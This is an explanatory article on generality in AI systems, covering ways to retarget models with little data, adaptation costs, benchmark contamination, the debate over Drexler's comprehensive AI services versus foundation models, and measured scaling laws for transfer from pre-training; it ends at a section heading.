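# Generality in AI systems: developing new services, transfer learning and retargeting with little data

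## What generality and retargeting mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is more general the more kinds of task it can do, or the more easily people can get it to do new ones. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and *training* is the automatic process that sets them. *Retargeting* means getting an existing model to do a task its developers did not build it for. A *service* is a bounded task, such as translating contracts or flagging suspicious payments, that an AI system performs for a person or another program.

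Developers once trained a separate model for nearly every service. Many now adapt a *foundation model*, which someone else has already trained on broad data. How widely these models can be adapted, and with how much effort, bears on an old dispute about whether broadly capable AI will look like one adaptable system or a large collection of specialised ones.

### Three uses of the word "general"

Some people call a system general because it does many things, others because it can learn many things. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence partly by this distinction. They object that definitions about doing require an evaluator to test the system on everything, with an ever-growing list of benchmarks. Definitions about learning provide a measure, the speed of adaptation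 to a new task. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is about learning, and so is Eric Drexler's idea of general intelligence as the capacity to develop new services.

The two properties come apart easily. A bundle of two hundred single-purpose programs does a great deal and learns nothing.

People also call a method "general" when it can be used to build many separate narrow systems. Miles Brundage warned against confusing this with generality in the systems themselves in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2016, just before DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, had already worked on Atari games, robots and dialogue with little hand-tuning, so the approach was fairly general. But he argued that progress on general approaches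 for building narrow systems does not entail much progress on general approaches for building general systems. General systems would need transfer learning, among other things, and that line of work had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". Five years later, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), also distinguished the general methodology that produced the Go player from the Go player itself, which was not general.

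*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) attributes the importance of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, to its generality, since it mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. In Brundage's terms, that generality belongs to the algorithm, because DeepMind trained a separate player for each game and a trained chess player could not play Go.

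Boris Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, draws the boundary differently again, by who does the adapting. If a person must rewrite the prompt or retrain the model whenever circumstances change, Kriuk counts the system as narrow, however many tasks it covers. This definition seems too blunt, because it puts today's language models in the same class as a spam filter, although he does allow for degrees of narrowness. But he is right that retargeting a model by prompt still takes somebody's labour. It is simpler to count that labour among the resources needed to add a task than to change the definition. Generality then means the range of tasks a system can do or can be made to do, judged together with the resources needed to add a new one.

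### Six ways to sort an insurer's mail

Suppose an insurer wants software to sort incoming letters into 12 categories, such as new claims, complaints and changes of address. Its staff have labelled 200 old letters, about 17 per category.

The insurer could train a new model *from scratch*, starting with random parameter values. Training software feeds in a letter, compares the model's output with the correct label, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. With only 200 letters, this will almost certainly fail, because the model has to learn both English and the insurer's filing system from them.

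*Pre-training* gets around that. A developer runs the same kind of procedure on an enormous body of text, with the task of predicting the next word. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters trained in this way. The insurer can take such a model and write a prompt that describes the 12 categories and perhaps includes some labelled letters. Brown and colleagues call this zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction, one-shot when it includes a single demonstration, and few-shot when it includes more, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. The whole practice is usually called *in-context learning*. It changes none of the model's parameters, so deleting the prompt removes the sorter.

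"Learning" is a debatable word for this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that writers use "adaptation" both for changes to parameters and for a fixed model's response to different instructions. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings by a fixed rule, so responsiveness alone is poor evidence of learning.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's parameters. The insurer starts from the pre-trained model and continues training it on the 200 labelled letters. Training from scratch failed, but this may work because of *transfer*, the effect of training on one task or body of data on performance in another. A model pre-trained on millions of pages about cars, floods and angry customers needs far fewer examples to learn to tell a windscreen claim from a complaint about one than an untrained model would. Transfer can also hurt. AI100 describes catastrophic interference,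 in which training on a new task destroys performance on earlier ones. If the insurer fine-tunes the model heavily on sorting letters, it may then write worse replies.

With *reinforcement learning*, the insurer doesn't need a correct answer for every letter. The model makes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The insurer might write a checker that looks up which department eventually closed each old case and gives the model a point for choosing that department. Such a checker can score years of unlabelled mail, but the model will also learn its faults. If the claims department often closes cases that belonged elsewhere, the model will learn to send similar letters to claims.

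*Architecture conversion* makes an existing model cheaper to run. If the sorter works but costs too much to run on forty thousand letters a day, engineers can replace the parts that need a lot of computation with parts that need less. For instance, they can replace the attention layers, which relate each word of a text to the others. They then train the altered model for a while to recover the performance it lost. The sorter does the same job and keeps most of what it learned before, but it gains no new categories.

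The insurer can also hand the whole job to an *AI agent*, a model connected to software that lets it run code, inspect the results and continue from there. Given the letters and a description of the goal, an agent can try several of these routes, compare them and deliver a working sorter. This complicates Brundage's distinction. In 2016, human researchers applied the general method to produce narrow programs. When an agent applies the method, the sorter is still narrow, but the agent is general in the sense that it can add new tasks, even if its own parameters never change.

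### What adaptation costs

*Adaptation cost* is the data, computation and human work needed to bring a model to a stated level on a new task. The definition includes the level because almost any method needs little of these if a bad sorter is acceptable. The insurer's adaptation cost is roughly as follows.

| Route | Data | Computation | Human work | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
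| Train from scratch | Thousands of labelled letters, far more than 200 | Modest for a small model | Labelling, model design | A new model exists, good for one task |
| Prompt | A description and a few letters | Almost none up front, but more per letter sorted | Writing and testing prompts | Only the prompt |
| Fine-tune | The 200 letters, and more if available | Small for a small model | Cleaning data, choosing settings | Some or all parameters |
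| Reinforcement learning | Unlabelled letters and a way to score them | High, with many attempts per letter | Building the checker and closing its loopholes | Some or all parameters |
| Convert the architecture | Mostly general text | Moderate to high | Specialist engineering | The model's structure and running cost |
| Ask an agent | The 200 letters and a description | The agent's own running, plus whatever it trains | A brief, and checking the result | A new sorter exists, and the agent's model is the same |

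Leaving pre-training out of these rows is an accounting choice. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate a one-off *system cost* $C$ from an *application cost* $C^j$ for each use $j$, so that $n$ uses cost $C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$ in total. As uses accumulate, each use's share of the system cost, $C/n$, shrinks toward zero, and the average cost per use approaches the average application cost. In their example, early speech recognition systems needed hours of customisation for each user, and later ones did not. It can therefore be worth spending heavily on $C$ if that makes every later $C^j$ small, which is roughly the economic case for foundation models. The case is much weaker for someone who has a single task and must pay for all the pre-training themselves.

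Human work is the resource most often left out of accounts of what an AI system required. *Green AI* (2019) gives the computation behind a machine-learning result as proportional to $E \cdot D \cdot H$, where $E$ is the computation needed to process one example, $D$ is the size of the training set, and $H$ is the number of experiments spent on tuning. Published results usually describe only the best configuration, so readers can't see $H$. An insurer that tries fifty prompts and reports the best has also run fifty experiments. Kriuk writes that in prompting and fine-tuning, "the human has been moved, not removed". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared what researchers had disclosed about 20 Atari-playing systems and found that none of the write-ups stated the hardware and almost none recorded the human handling.

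A score on a new task is hard to interpret without these figures. Two letter sorters might both reach 90% accuracy, one from 200 letters and an afternoon of work, the other from 200,000 letters and six months of a team's time. If the insurer then wants 15 categories instead of 12, the firm with the first sorter can be ready the next day, while the other has to start labelling more letters. Brundage wanted to adjust AlphaGo's performance for hardware, data and effort for the same reason. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and hardware alone accounted for the difference between amateur and professional strength. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts on Go. Brundage wrote that the result would have meant something quite different if DeepMind had reached the same strength with its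 existing Atari algorithm.

A system that takes little work to adapt is often slower and more expensive to run. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a task close to the insurer's, sorting survey answers into 16 classes. A small trained model took 12 minutes to process 10,000 records and scored 96% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Prompting GPT-3.5 took 6 hours and scored 83%. GPT-3.5 is old, and the accuracy gap may not hold for newer models, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports a similar result against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across four standard datasets, small fine-tuned models matched and often beat the prompted ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. However, those small models were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled texts, so the comparison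 is useful to a firm that already has that much data but is little guide for one with 200 letters.

### Whether a task is new

Retargeting means getting a model to do something new, and it is hard to establish that a task is new to the model. The insurer's letters are private, so they were presumably not in the pre-training data, but the web is full of complaints, claim forms and examples of people sorting text by topic. If a prompted model sorts the mail well at the first attempt, it may have learned the task from the prompt, or the prompt may only have triggered something it had already learned in pre-training.

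Brown and colleagues raised this doubt about their own results. They describe a spectrum of what a model might be doing with its training examples. At one end, the examples come from the same source as the test. Further along, the model recognizes the same task in another format, or adapts to a particular style of a familiar task. At the other end, it learns an entirely new skill. They thought translation must be learned in pre-training, while tasks with nonsense words seemed more likely to be learned from scratch. In the insurer's case, "complaint" is near the familiar end, while K7, a category for letters about policies inherited from a firm the insurer bought in 2009, is much further toward the other end.

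Later experiments suggest that prompting mixes the two. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) summarises earlier findings that how inputs are paired with answers in a prompt's demonstrations matters less than expected. If wrong labels do little harm, the demonstrations must partly serve to remind the model which task is wanted. *The Prompt Report* (2024) points out that the original definition of in-context learning left open whether the model learns a new task, though practitioners often use the term as if it does.

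The insurer doesn't need to care whether pre-training already covered its task, because its mail gets sorted either way. But this matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next task. A model that needs little adaptation for a task that pre-training covered may need much more for one that it didn't.

One way to try to settle the question is to search the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that share the logic of a test question in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all the data from later training stages but only a 1% sample of the pre-training text. Even so, they found duplicates for 76% of the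 problems in a test set of competition programming questions (CodeForces) and for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises (MBPP). The Python result is perhaps unsurprising, since the exercises include common tasks like flattening a nested list, which thousands of programmers have written code for. More troubling, no standard filter for removing test material caught more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

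They also measured how much this can distort a score. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on the questions it had not trained on still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores did not improve on a related set of detective stories, which they took as a sign that the gain was specific to the benchmark. That inference is weaker than the other findings because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the detective stories to begin with. Outsiders cannot run the search on models whose developers keep the training data secret.

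The alternative is to build tasks that cannot have been in the training data. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a generator that invents a small language for every prompt. In one language, the ending "-lu" marks a single thing, "-ek" a small one and "-an" a big one, and the test asks for a combination of endings that appeared in none of the examples. *CL-bench* (2026) takes a more practical approach, using 500 long contexts with knowledge that its designers believe pre-training could not have supplied. Neither makes a task entirely new. Word endings are a familiar idea even when the particular endings are invented, and Brown and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what humans learn from scratch either.

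A test of transfer needs tasks that are related to the practice tasks but not too similar to them. *GDPevo* (2026), which measures whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, found that when practice tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an agent that improves may only be reusing a template. When the practice is unrelated to the test, a failure to improve is uninformative because there was nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across five practice tasks, recombines them in five test tasks, and records in advance which parts of each test the practice covered.

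## The argument over many services or one adaptable model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave definite form to the dispute over whether broadly capable AI will be one adaptable system or many specialised ones. Writers on AI risk had mostly pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. Drexler argued that a growing collection of bounded services could do the same work, as long as it included services that build other services. He called this *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" has the same role in CAIS as "general" has in AGI.

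OpenAI published GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, about a month after the report. Drexler therefore wrote about generality just before foundation models became familiar, and much of the later argument is about how far these models contradict his account.

### An ability that belongs to no single system

People call a child intelligent because she learns fast and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. Learning ability and competence usually go together in humans, so using one word for both does little harm. Drexler thinks it has done harm in AI, where the standard definition of superintelligence, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1966, mentions only competence. Drexler imagines an expert who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still call this expert intelligent for solving a hard problem, even though he would learn nothing from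 it.

Software developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a model, stop, and release a copy that never changes. Learning can also happen away from where the model is used. A thousand self-driving cars can send their records to one training centre, which produces a better driving model and sends it back to all of them.

According to Drexler, general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In computing, developing a capability means implementing a system that has it, and the system that does the implementing need not change. The ability to learn is therefore another capability that can be offered as a service, and several systems can share the work. Some services might propose designs, while others train the new system, attack it to find faults, predict whether people would approve of it and monitor it after release. Drexler calls this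 "a pool of functionality". No single service in the pool can do everything, but together they can develop a new service for a client's unfamiliar task.

The definition seems right in that a pool able to build any service on demand would be general by any reasonable standard. But the definition leaves out the time and data needed to build each service. A pool that needs two years and a million labelled examples for each new service is general only in a weak sense.

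### Services as tiles

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Translating French contracts is near translating French letters and far from playing Go. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service yet performs. The space has many dimensions because tasks differ in many respects, such as subject, type of output and required speed.

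He thought that engineers might build something like this literally. Neural networks already convert images, sentences and products into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and they give similar things similar lists. If a network assigned an embedding $t$ to each task and an embedding $v$ to each service, a program could send each task to the service with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\cos(t,v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

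The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and in a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for most random pairs. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and that Alibaba was already using to recommend products. It is harder to learn embeddings in which closeness predicts how well a service will perform a task, and on this problem Drexler mostly offers questions for experiment.

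Suppose the insurer's letters fall into a gap. A *metalearning* system, which has learned how to learn new tasks, could fill it by training a new sorter. Drexler draws such a system as a large tile because it can serve a wide region of tasks. He makes its first use slow and expensive because someone has to supply data and computation and wait for the training to finish. The next firm with the same kind of letters can use the new sorter, a small, fast tile that now fills the gap. Drexler places automated AI research behind metalearning, as a still larger and more expensive tile. For tasks that metalearning cannot handle, it would search over architectures, training methods and datasets.

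Many narrow services can together cover as many tasks as a few broad models, so no single model urgently needs to be broad. This argument holds for coverage, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to achieve that coverage.

Drexler expected specialisation to last because it has worked well among people. A company's chemist and its financial manager can train in parallel because what one learns doesn't depend much on what the other learns, and the person who coordinates them needs only a small part of either's knowledge. He argued that merging all these jobs into one opaque system would only reproduce the divisions inside it, where nobody could see them. However, the chemist and the financial manager both first spent a dozen years at school learning general skills such as reading, counting and following instructions.

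His most striking technical example also supports his case less than it seems to. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues built a translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few "experts" from a pool of thousands of small networks. The experts began with the same architecture and specialised during training in particular features of grammar and meaning. But they all learned together as parts of one model with one task, and no client could have used one of them as a separate service. Someone who expects a single large model to dominate can therefore accept this kind of specialisation.

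### What a shared model saves

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had left out foundation models, the equivalent of the chemist's schooling. He read Drexler's report as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest. This approach is extremely wasteful unless training is cheap. Barnett thought that generality now lay in how efficiently one large model transfers what it has learned to almost any other task.

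This is slightly unfair to Drexler, who did mention transfer. He suggested searching task space for trained networks close to a new task, as candidates for fine-tuning, and he counted the reuse of one service by many others as a form of transfer learning. But he described new services that draw on those closest to them, rather than one very expensive model from which nearly all the others are derived.

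Barnett made the point with invented prices. Suppose that training a separate system to automate a task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion each time. Suppose that developers can instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost $1.099 trillion.

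To generalise, let $F$ be the cost of the shared model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to one task and $s$ the cost of a separate system for that task. ($F$ and $a$ correspond to the system cost and application cost of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues.) For $n$ tasks, sharing is cheaper when

$$F + na < ns, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > \frac{F}{s-a},$$

provided that $a$ is less than $s$. If adaptation costs as much as starting again, sharing never pays. The shared route's cost, as a fraction of the cost of separate systems, is

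$$\frac{F + na}{ns} = \frac{F}{ns} + \frac{a}{s}.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the ratio tends to $a/s$. Over many tasks, the price of the shared model hardly matters, and the saving depends on the cost of retargeting it. The table compares Barnett's $1 billion adaptation cost with one of $500 billion, keeping his other prices the same.

| Tasks | Separate systems | Shared model, $a$ = $1 billion | Shared model, $a$ = $500 billion |
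|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.499 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $1.999 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $5.999 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $50.999 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion | $500.999 trillion |

Even at $500 billion per task, the shared model costs less than separate systems from the second task onward, though it saves only $1 billion on the first two. Its total cost can never fall below half that of separate systems, whereas with Barnett's figure the ratio approaches a thousandth. The price per task also affects the pace of automation. Once someone has paid for the general model, another $1 trillion buys a thousand new tasks at $1 billion each, or two at $500 billion. The economy could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything at the low price,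 as Barnett expected, while at the high price automation would spread slowly, one task at a time, even though every service came from the same model.

Real tasks also differ from one another. If task $i$ costs $s_i$ to do separately and $a_i$ by adaptation, a sensible planner who has the shared model pays the smaller of the two each time, for a total of

$$F + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(a_i, s_i).$$

The planner should build the shared model only if the savings on the tasks where adaptation is cheaper add up to more than $F$. So even if a foundation model is very successful, separately trained systems could still be cheaper for some tasks, most likely tasks unlike anything in the model's pre-training data. Experiments on transfer can show how quickly $a_i$ rises as tasks get further from that data, whereas the trillion-dollar example assumes the answer.

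A shared model for small tasks needs a great many customers to recover its cost. Suppose the insurer could buy a letter sorter trained from scratch for $50,000, or adapt a shared model for $2,000, and that the shared model cost $100 million to build. Each adaptation saves $48,000, so the shared model is cheaper overall from the 2,084th task. No insurer has that many kinds of mail to sort, but a company that sells the use of its model to thousands of firms can easily reach that number.

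### Few suppliers and many products

Barnett predicted from this that only a few firms would supply the best base models, because the fixed cost of training one is so high. A large supplier can spread $F$ over more tasks, so it can undercut a small one. He thought a firm a hundredfold behind the leader would have effectively no market. Any fault in a base model could then carry over into thousands of products built on it.

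The reasoning about fixed costs is standard economics and seems sound for firms that compete to have the best model, but it is less secure for other firms. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can adapt it without paying $F$. The insurer doesn't need the best model to recognise a change of address, so a supplier well behind the leader could still win its business.

Barnett also conceded that running costs favour specialised models. If the general model costs $r_g$ per use and a small specialised one costs $r_s$, the extra money spent on building the specialised model comes back after

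$$m = \frac{s-a}{r_g-r_s}$$

uses. For the insurer, the extra cost is $48,000. If the small model saves one cent per letter, it pays for itself after 4.8 million letters, or 120 days at forty thousand letters a day. The gap in running speed that Mathur and colleagues found points the same way.

Barnett still expected firms to fine-tune a large model and then compress it as far as the task allowed, rather than return to training from scratch. A model for translation might be compressed a lot, but one doing the work of a chief executive might be compressed very little, since almost any ability could turn out to be useful. On this view, the economy would contain many specialised models, as in Drexler's account, but they would be built from a few large models that were expensive to train, as in Barnett's.

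### Go, faces and translation

Drexler had a technical reason to expect separate networks. In 2019, the networks that recognised faces were different from those that classified images in general, and both were very different from those that played Go or translated text. He wrote that it would be surprising if any single architecture were optimal for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

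Progress in translation and vision counts against this doubt. The transformer, an architecture built around attention layers, was introduced in 2017 for translation, and developers have since used it widely for images too. Large models now translate, summarise, write code and describe pictures with one set of parameters. Go supports Drexler's view better. The programs that surpassed human players combined a network trained only on Go with a search through possible moves, and being able to explain the rules does not give a model that skill.

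His statement was also narrower than it may sound. An architecture can work well on three tasks without being optimal for any of them, and using the same architecture for several tasks doesn't produce a single model that does them all. A firm that trains one transformer on faces, another on Go and a third on translation has three narrow systems, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. His assumption that breadth in a single trained network would be hard to get has held up less well. He wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", but large models trained to predict web text turned out to gain a fair amount of generality as a by-product.

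Drexler accepted much of this when he revisited the subject in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many of them. He also conceded that these models significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of services. But he thought his abstract model still fitted reality well. Firms were using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts to turn general models into focused products, and he expected the best services to combine several models.

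He can fairly say that he defined services by what they do, whatever kind of system performs them. But this definition makes his account very hard to refute, because if one model that performs a hundred tasks counts as a hundred services, almost any future would fit. His claims about cost and structure are easier to test, and foundation models are stronger evidence against those claims than his 2023 assessment suggests.

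### Do the tasks come apart?

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) raised a version of the foundation-model objection four years before Barnett. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. People use mostly the same faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient. A merged system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

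That is close to a description of a foundation model with in-context learning, although Ngo expected such a system to come from training agents in simulated worlds, and much of the breadth actually came from predicting text. He also wrote that learning to learn did not fit naturally into CAIS, though strictly speaking it does, since metalearning is one of Drexler's large tiles. But Drexler's tile is slow and costly on first use, whereas a prompted model can attempt a new task within seconds. If a tile is both very large and quick to use, the small tiles around it need some other advantage, such as a lower running cost or better accuracy.

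Ngo also objected that some tasks can't be divided among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. Even when a task can be divided, something has to choose and combine the services for each new job, and he thought this would take a broad understanding of the world. In that case, the coordinator would need much of the generality itself. Drexler's embedding search seems inadequate here, since finding a translator and a tax expert is much easier than working out that a job needs both.

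Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that networks trained *end to end*, meaning on a whole job from input to output, tend to beat systems that engineers have assembled from separately designed parts (quoted in Robin Hanson, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, 2019). This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Shah still expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation, but he thought a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

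He has been largely right about language. A single network now does what used to take separate programs for grammar, word meaning and translation. But his view fits the models themselves better than the products built around them. Companies routinely connect language models to search engines, databases and calculators, because a model with a calculator is cheaper and more reliable at arithmetic than a model without one. An AI agent that builds a letter sorter is another mixed case, since a general model directs the process and ordinary software does much of the work.

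### Lumps of work and lumps of progress

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had doubted the value of general software long before this. He wrote *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997) in the week that a computer beat the world's best chess player, and noted that the winning system was fairly narrow. He argued that general software runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. People already have a vast stock of common sense that would be daunting for programmers to write down. Many people also spend all day on one narrow task, so an employer may not gain much from a machine with broader abilities. He concluded that people might keep doing the most general work for a long time while computers took over the routine parts.

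Pre-training has removed one of these drawbacks. Nobody had to write the common sense down, because models could learn much of it from text that people had written for other reasons. The loss of speed remains, and Barnett concedes it in his argument about running costs.

In his comments on Drexler, Hanson distinguishes two kinds of lumpiness. Tasks are lumpy if it is much more efficient for one system to do a large group of them than to divide them among several systems. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few big jumps instead of many small steps. Drexler had argued that tasks are not lumpy, and Hanson had argued the same about innovation.

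Hanson compared large AI systems with large firms. Most scholars today don't think that unregulated firms would become huge, though Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it would be hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise it does better to buy it. By analogy, an AI system should absorb a task only when there is a particular gain from keeping it inside. Hanson thought the critics had read too much into the lack of visible structure in current models. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

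The comparison with firms is helpful, but it leaves out the most important difference, which is that learning one task can make a model better at others. A firm that takes on accounting has to hire accountants, whose skill does little for its chemistry. A model that learns to read contracts also gets better at reading letters, and its owner can copy the improved model at almost no cost. As long as transfer between tasks is strong, developers have a reason to combine them in one model, while firms mostly lack such a reason to combine different kinds of work. Where transfer is weak, Hanson's expectation of many smaller systems looks much more plausible.

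Hanson's claims about innovation hold up better. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that AI progress is unlikely to be lumpy enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. Foundation models are compatible with that view, because one model may cover thousands of tasks and still be only a modest improvement on the model before it. Barnett presented the sudden fall in costs as the opposite of what Hanson had predicted, but he also accepted that generality comes in degrees and had grown from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4.

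Developers would therefore spend his $999 billion in stages, and each stage would make some further tasks cheap to add. In 2023 Barnett guessed that it would take five to ten orders of magnitude more training computation to get from a model that could automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything people do. He expected a fast transition at the low end, which is a factor of 100,000. The high end is a factor of ten billion, which would leave room for many generations of models in between.

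## Measured laws of transfer from pre-training

Barnett's comparison of one shared model with many separate ones depends on the resources needed to adapt the shared model to each new task, and he invented that figure. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) had already measured how much task data pre-training saves, which is one part of it. Their result is a *scaling law*, a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and amount of data. Performance here means *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Lower loss is better, but it never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

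### Transfer counted in characters

Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied transfer from English to the programming language Python, which borrows some English words but is otherwise very different. They trained one set of models on Python from scratch. They pre-trained a second set on web pages, books and Wikipedia, and a third on an equal mix of that text and code in other programming languages, such as C and Java. Then they fine-tuned both pre-trained sets on Python. They varied model size and the amount of Python each by a factor of about 10,000, and continued each run until the model stopped improving.

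Suppose a pre-trained model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount, $D_T$, is the *effective data transferred*. This measure is easier to use than loss, because data has a price, while a fall in loss from 1.3 to 1.2 means little to most people.

When Python was scarce, a short formula fitted the results:

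$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of model parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constant $k$ and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data.

| Pre-training data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Python data is "scarce" when it is at most a tenth of what a model of a given size would need to get within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python. In this range, the fit covers four orders of magnitude in model size but only three in task data.

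Dividing $D_T$ by $D_F$ gives a multiplier, roughly the factor by which pre-training stretches the task data:

$$\frac{D_T}{D_F} = \frac{k \, N^{\beta}}{D_F^{\,1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose a model with 40 million parameters is fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of the insurer's 200 letters if each runs to 1,500 characters. For text pre-training, $N^{0.38}$ is about 774 and $D_F^{0.82}$ about 31,000, so the multiplier is 19,000 × 774 / 31,000, or about 475. The fine-tuned model therefore does as well as one trained from scratch on more than 140 million characters. Pre-training on the mixture raises the multiplier to about 1,800. A figure caption in the paper gives a text multiplier of about 1,000 for the same case, based on the plotted curves. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a formula that covers such a wide range, but it means the formula gives only a rough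 estimate of how much data a project needs.

The multiplier falls quickly as task data accumulates. It drops from 475 with 300,000 characters of Python to about 72 with 3 million. The effective data still grows, but only by about half, from about 142 million characters to 215 million. A model ten times larger would increase $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4, slightly more than a hundredfold increase in task data would. Model size has this effect only after pre-training. When Hernandez and colleagues trained ever larger models from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python, the loss stopped falling, while the pre-trained models kept improving with size.

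They interpreted the exponents as measures of generality and of closeness between bodies of data. $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of pre-training, so they supposed that it depends only on the architecture and the target, and measures how well that architecture generalises on the target. $\alpha$ was smaller for the mixture, which contains code, and they took a small $\alpha$ to mean that the two bodies of data are close. This is plausible because $\alpha$ would be zero if the pre-training data were itself Python. That data would be worth a fixed number of characters however much Python came later, so $D_T$ would not depend on $D_F$. They called the closeness *directed* because English may help with Python more than Python helps with English.

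This interpretation rests on only two values of $\alpha$, one target language and one architecture. $\alpha$ alone is also a poor guide to transfer. The mixture has the smaller $\alpha$, which would mean less effective data if $k$ were unchanged, and it transfers more only because its $k$ is eleven times larger. Hernandez and colleagues had expected the other programming languages to help even more than they did. They concluded that, when there is enough target data, training on the target language itself is much better than training on similar languages.

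They also had to rule out a simpler explanation, that the web text already contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. So they added that much Python to the pre-training data. If stray Python explained the whole result, this should have doubled the effective data, but it grew 4.5 times. By that arithmetic, stray Python accounts for less than a third of the original effect and the rest is transfer.

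They extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 fine-tuned on a single character of Python, and estimated that pre-training on text was worth 370 million characters of Python. Going from one character to 300 characters of examples would multiply the effective data by 2.8, which might help explain why large models learn from a handful of examples in a prompt. They call this speculative because the model is two orders of magnitude larger than their largest, the dataset is five orders of magnitude smaller than their smallest, and the estimate treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

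### What more pre-training cannot remove

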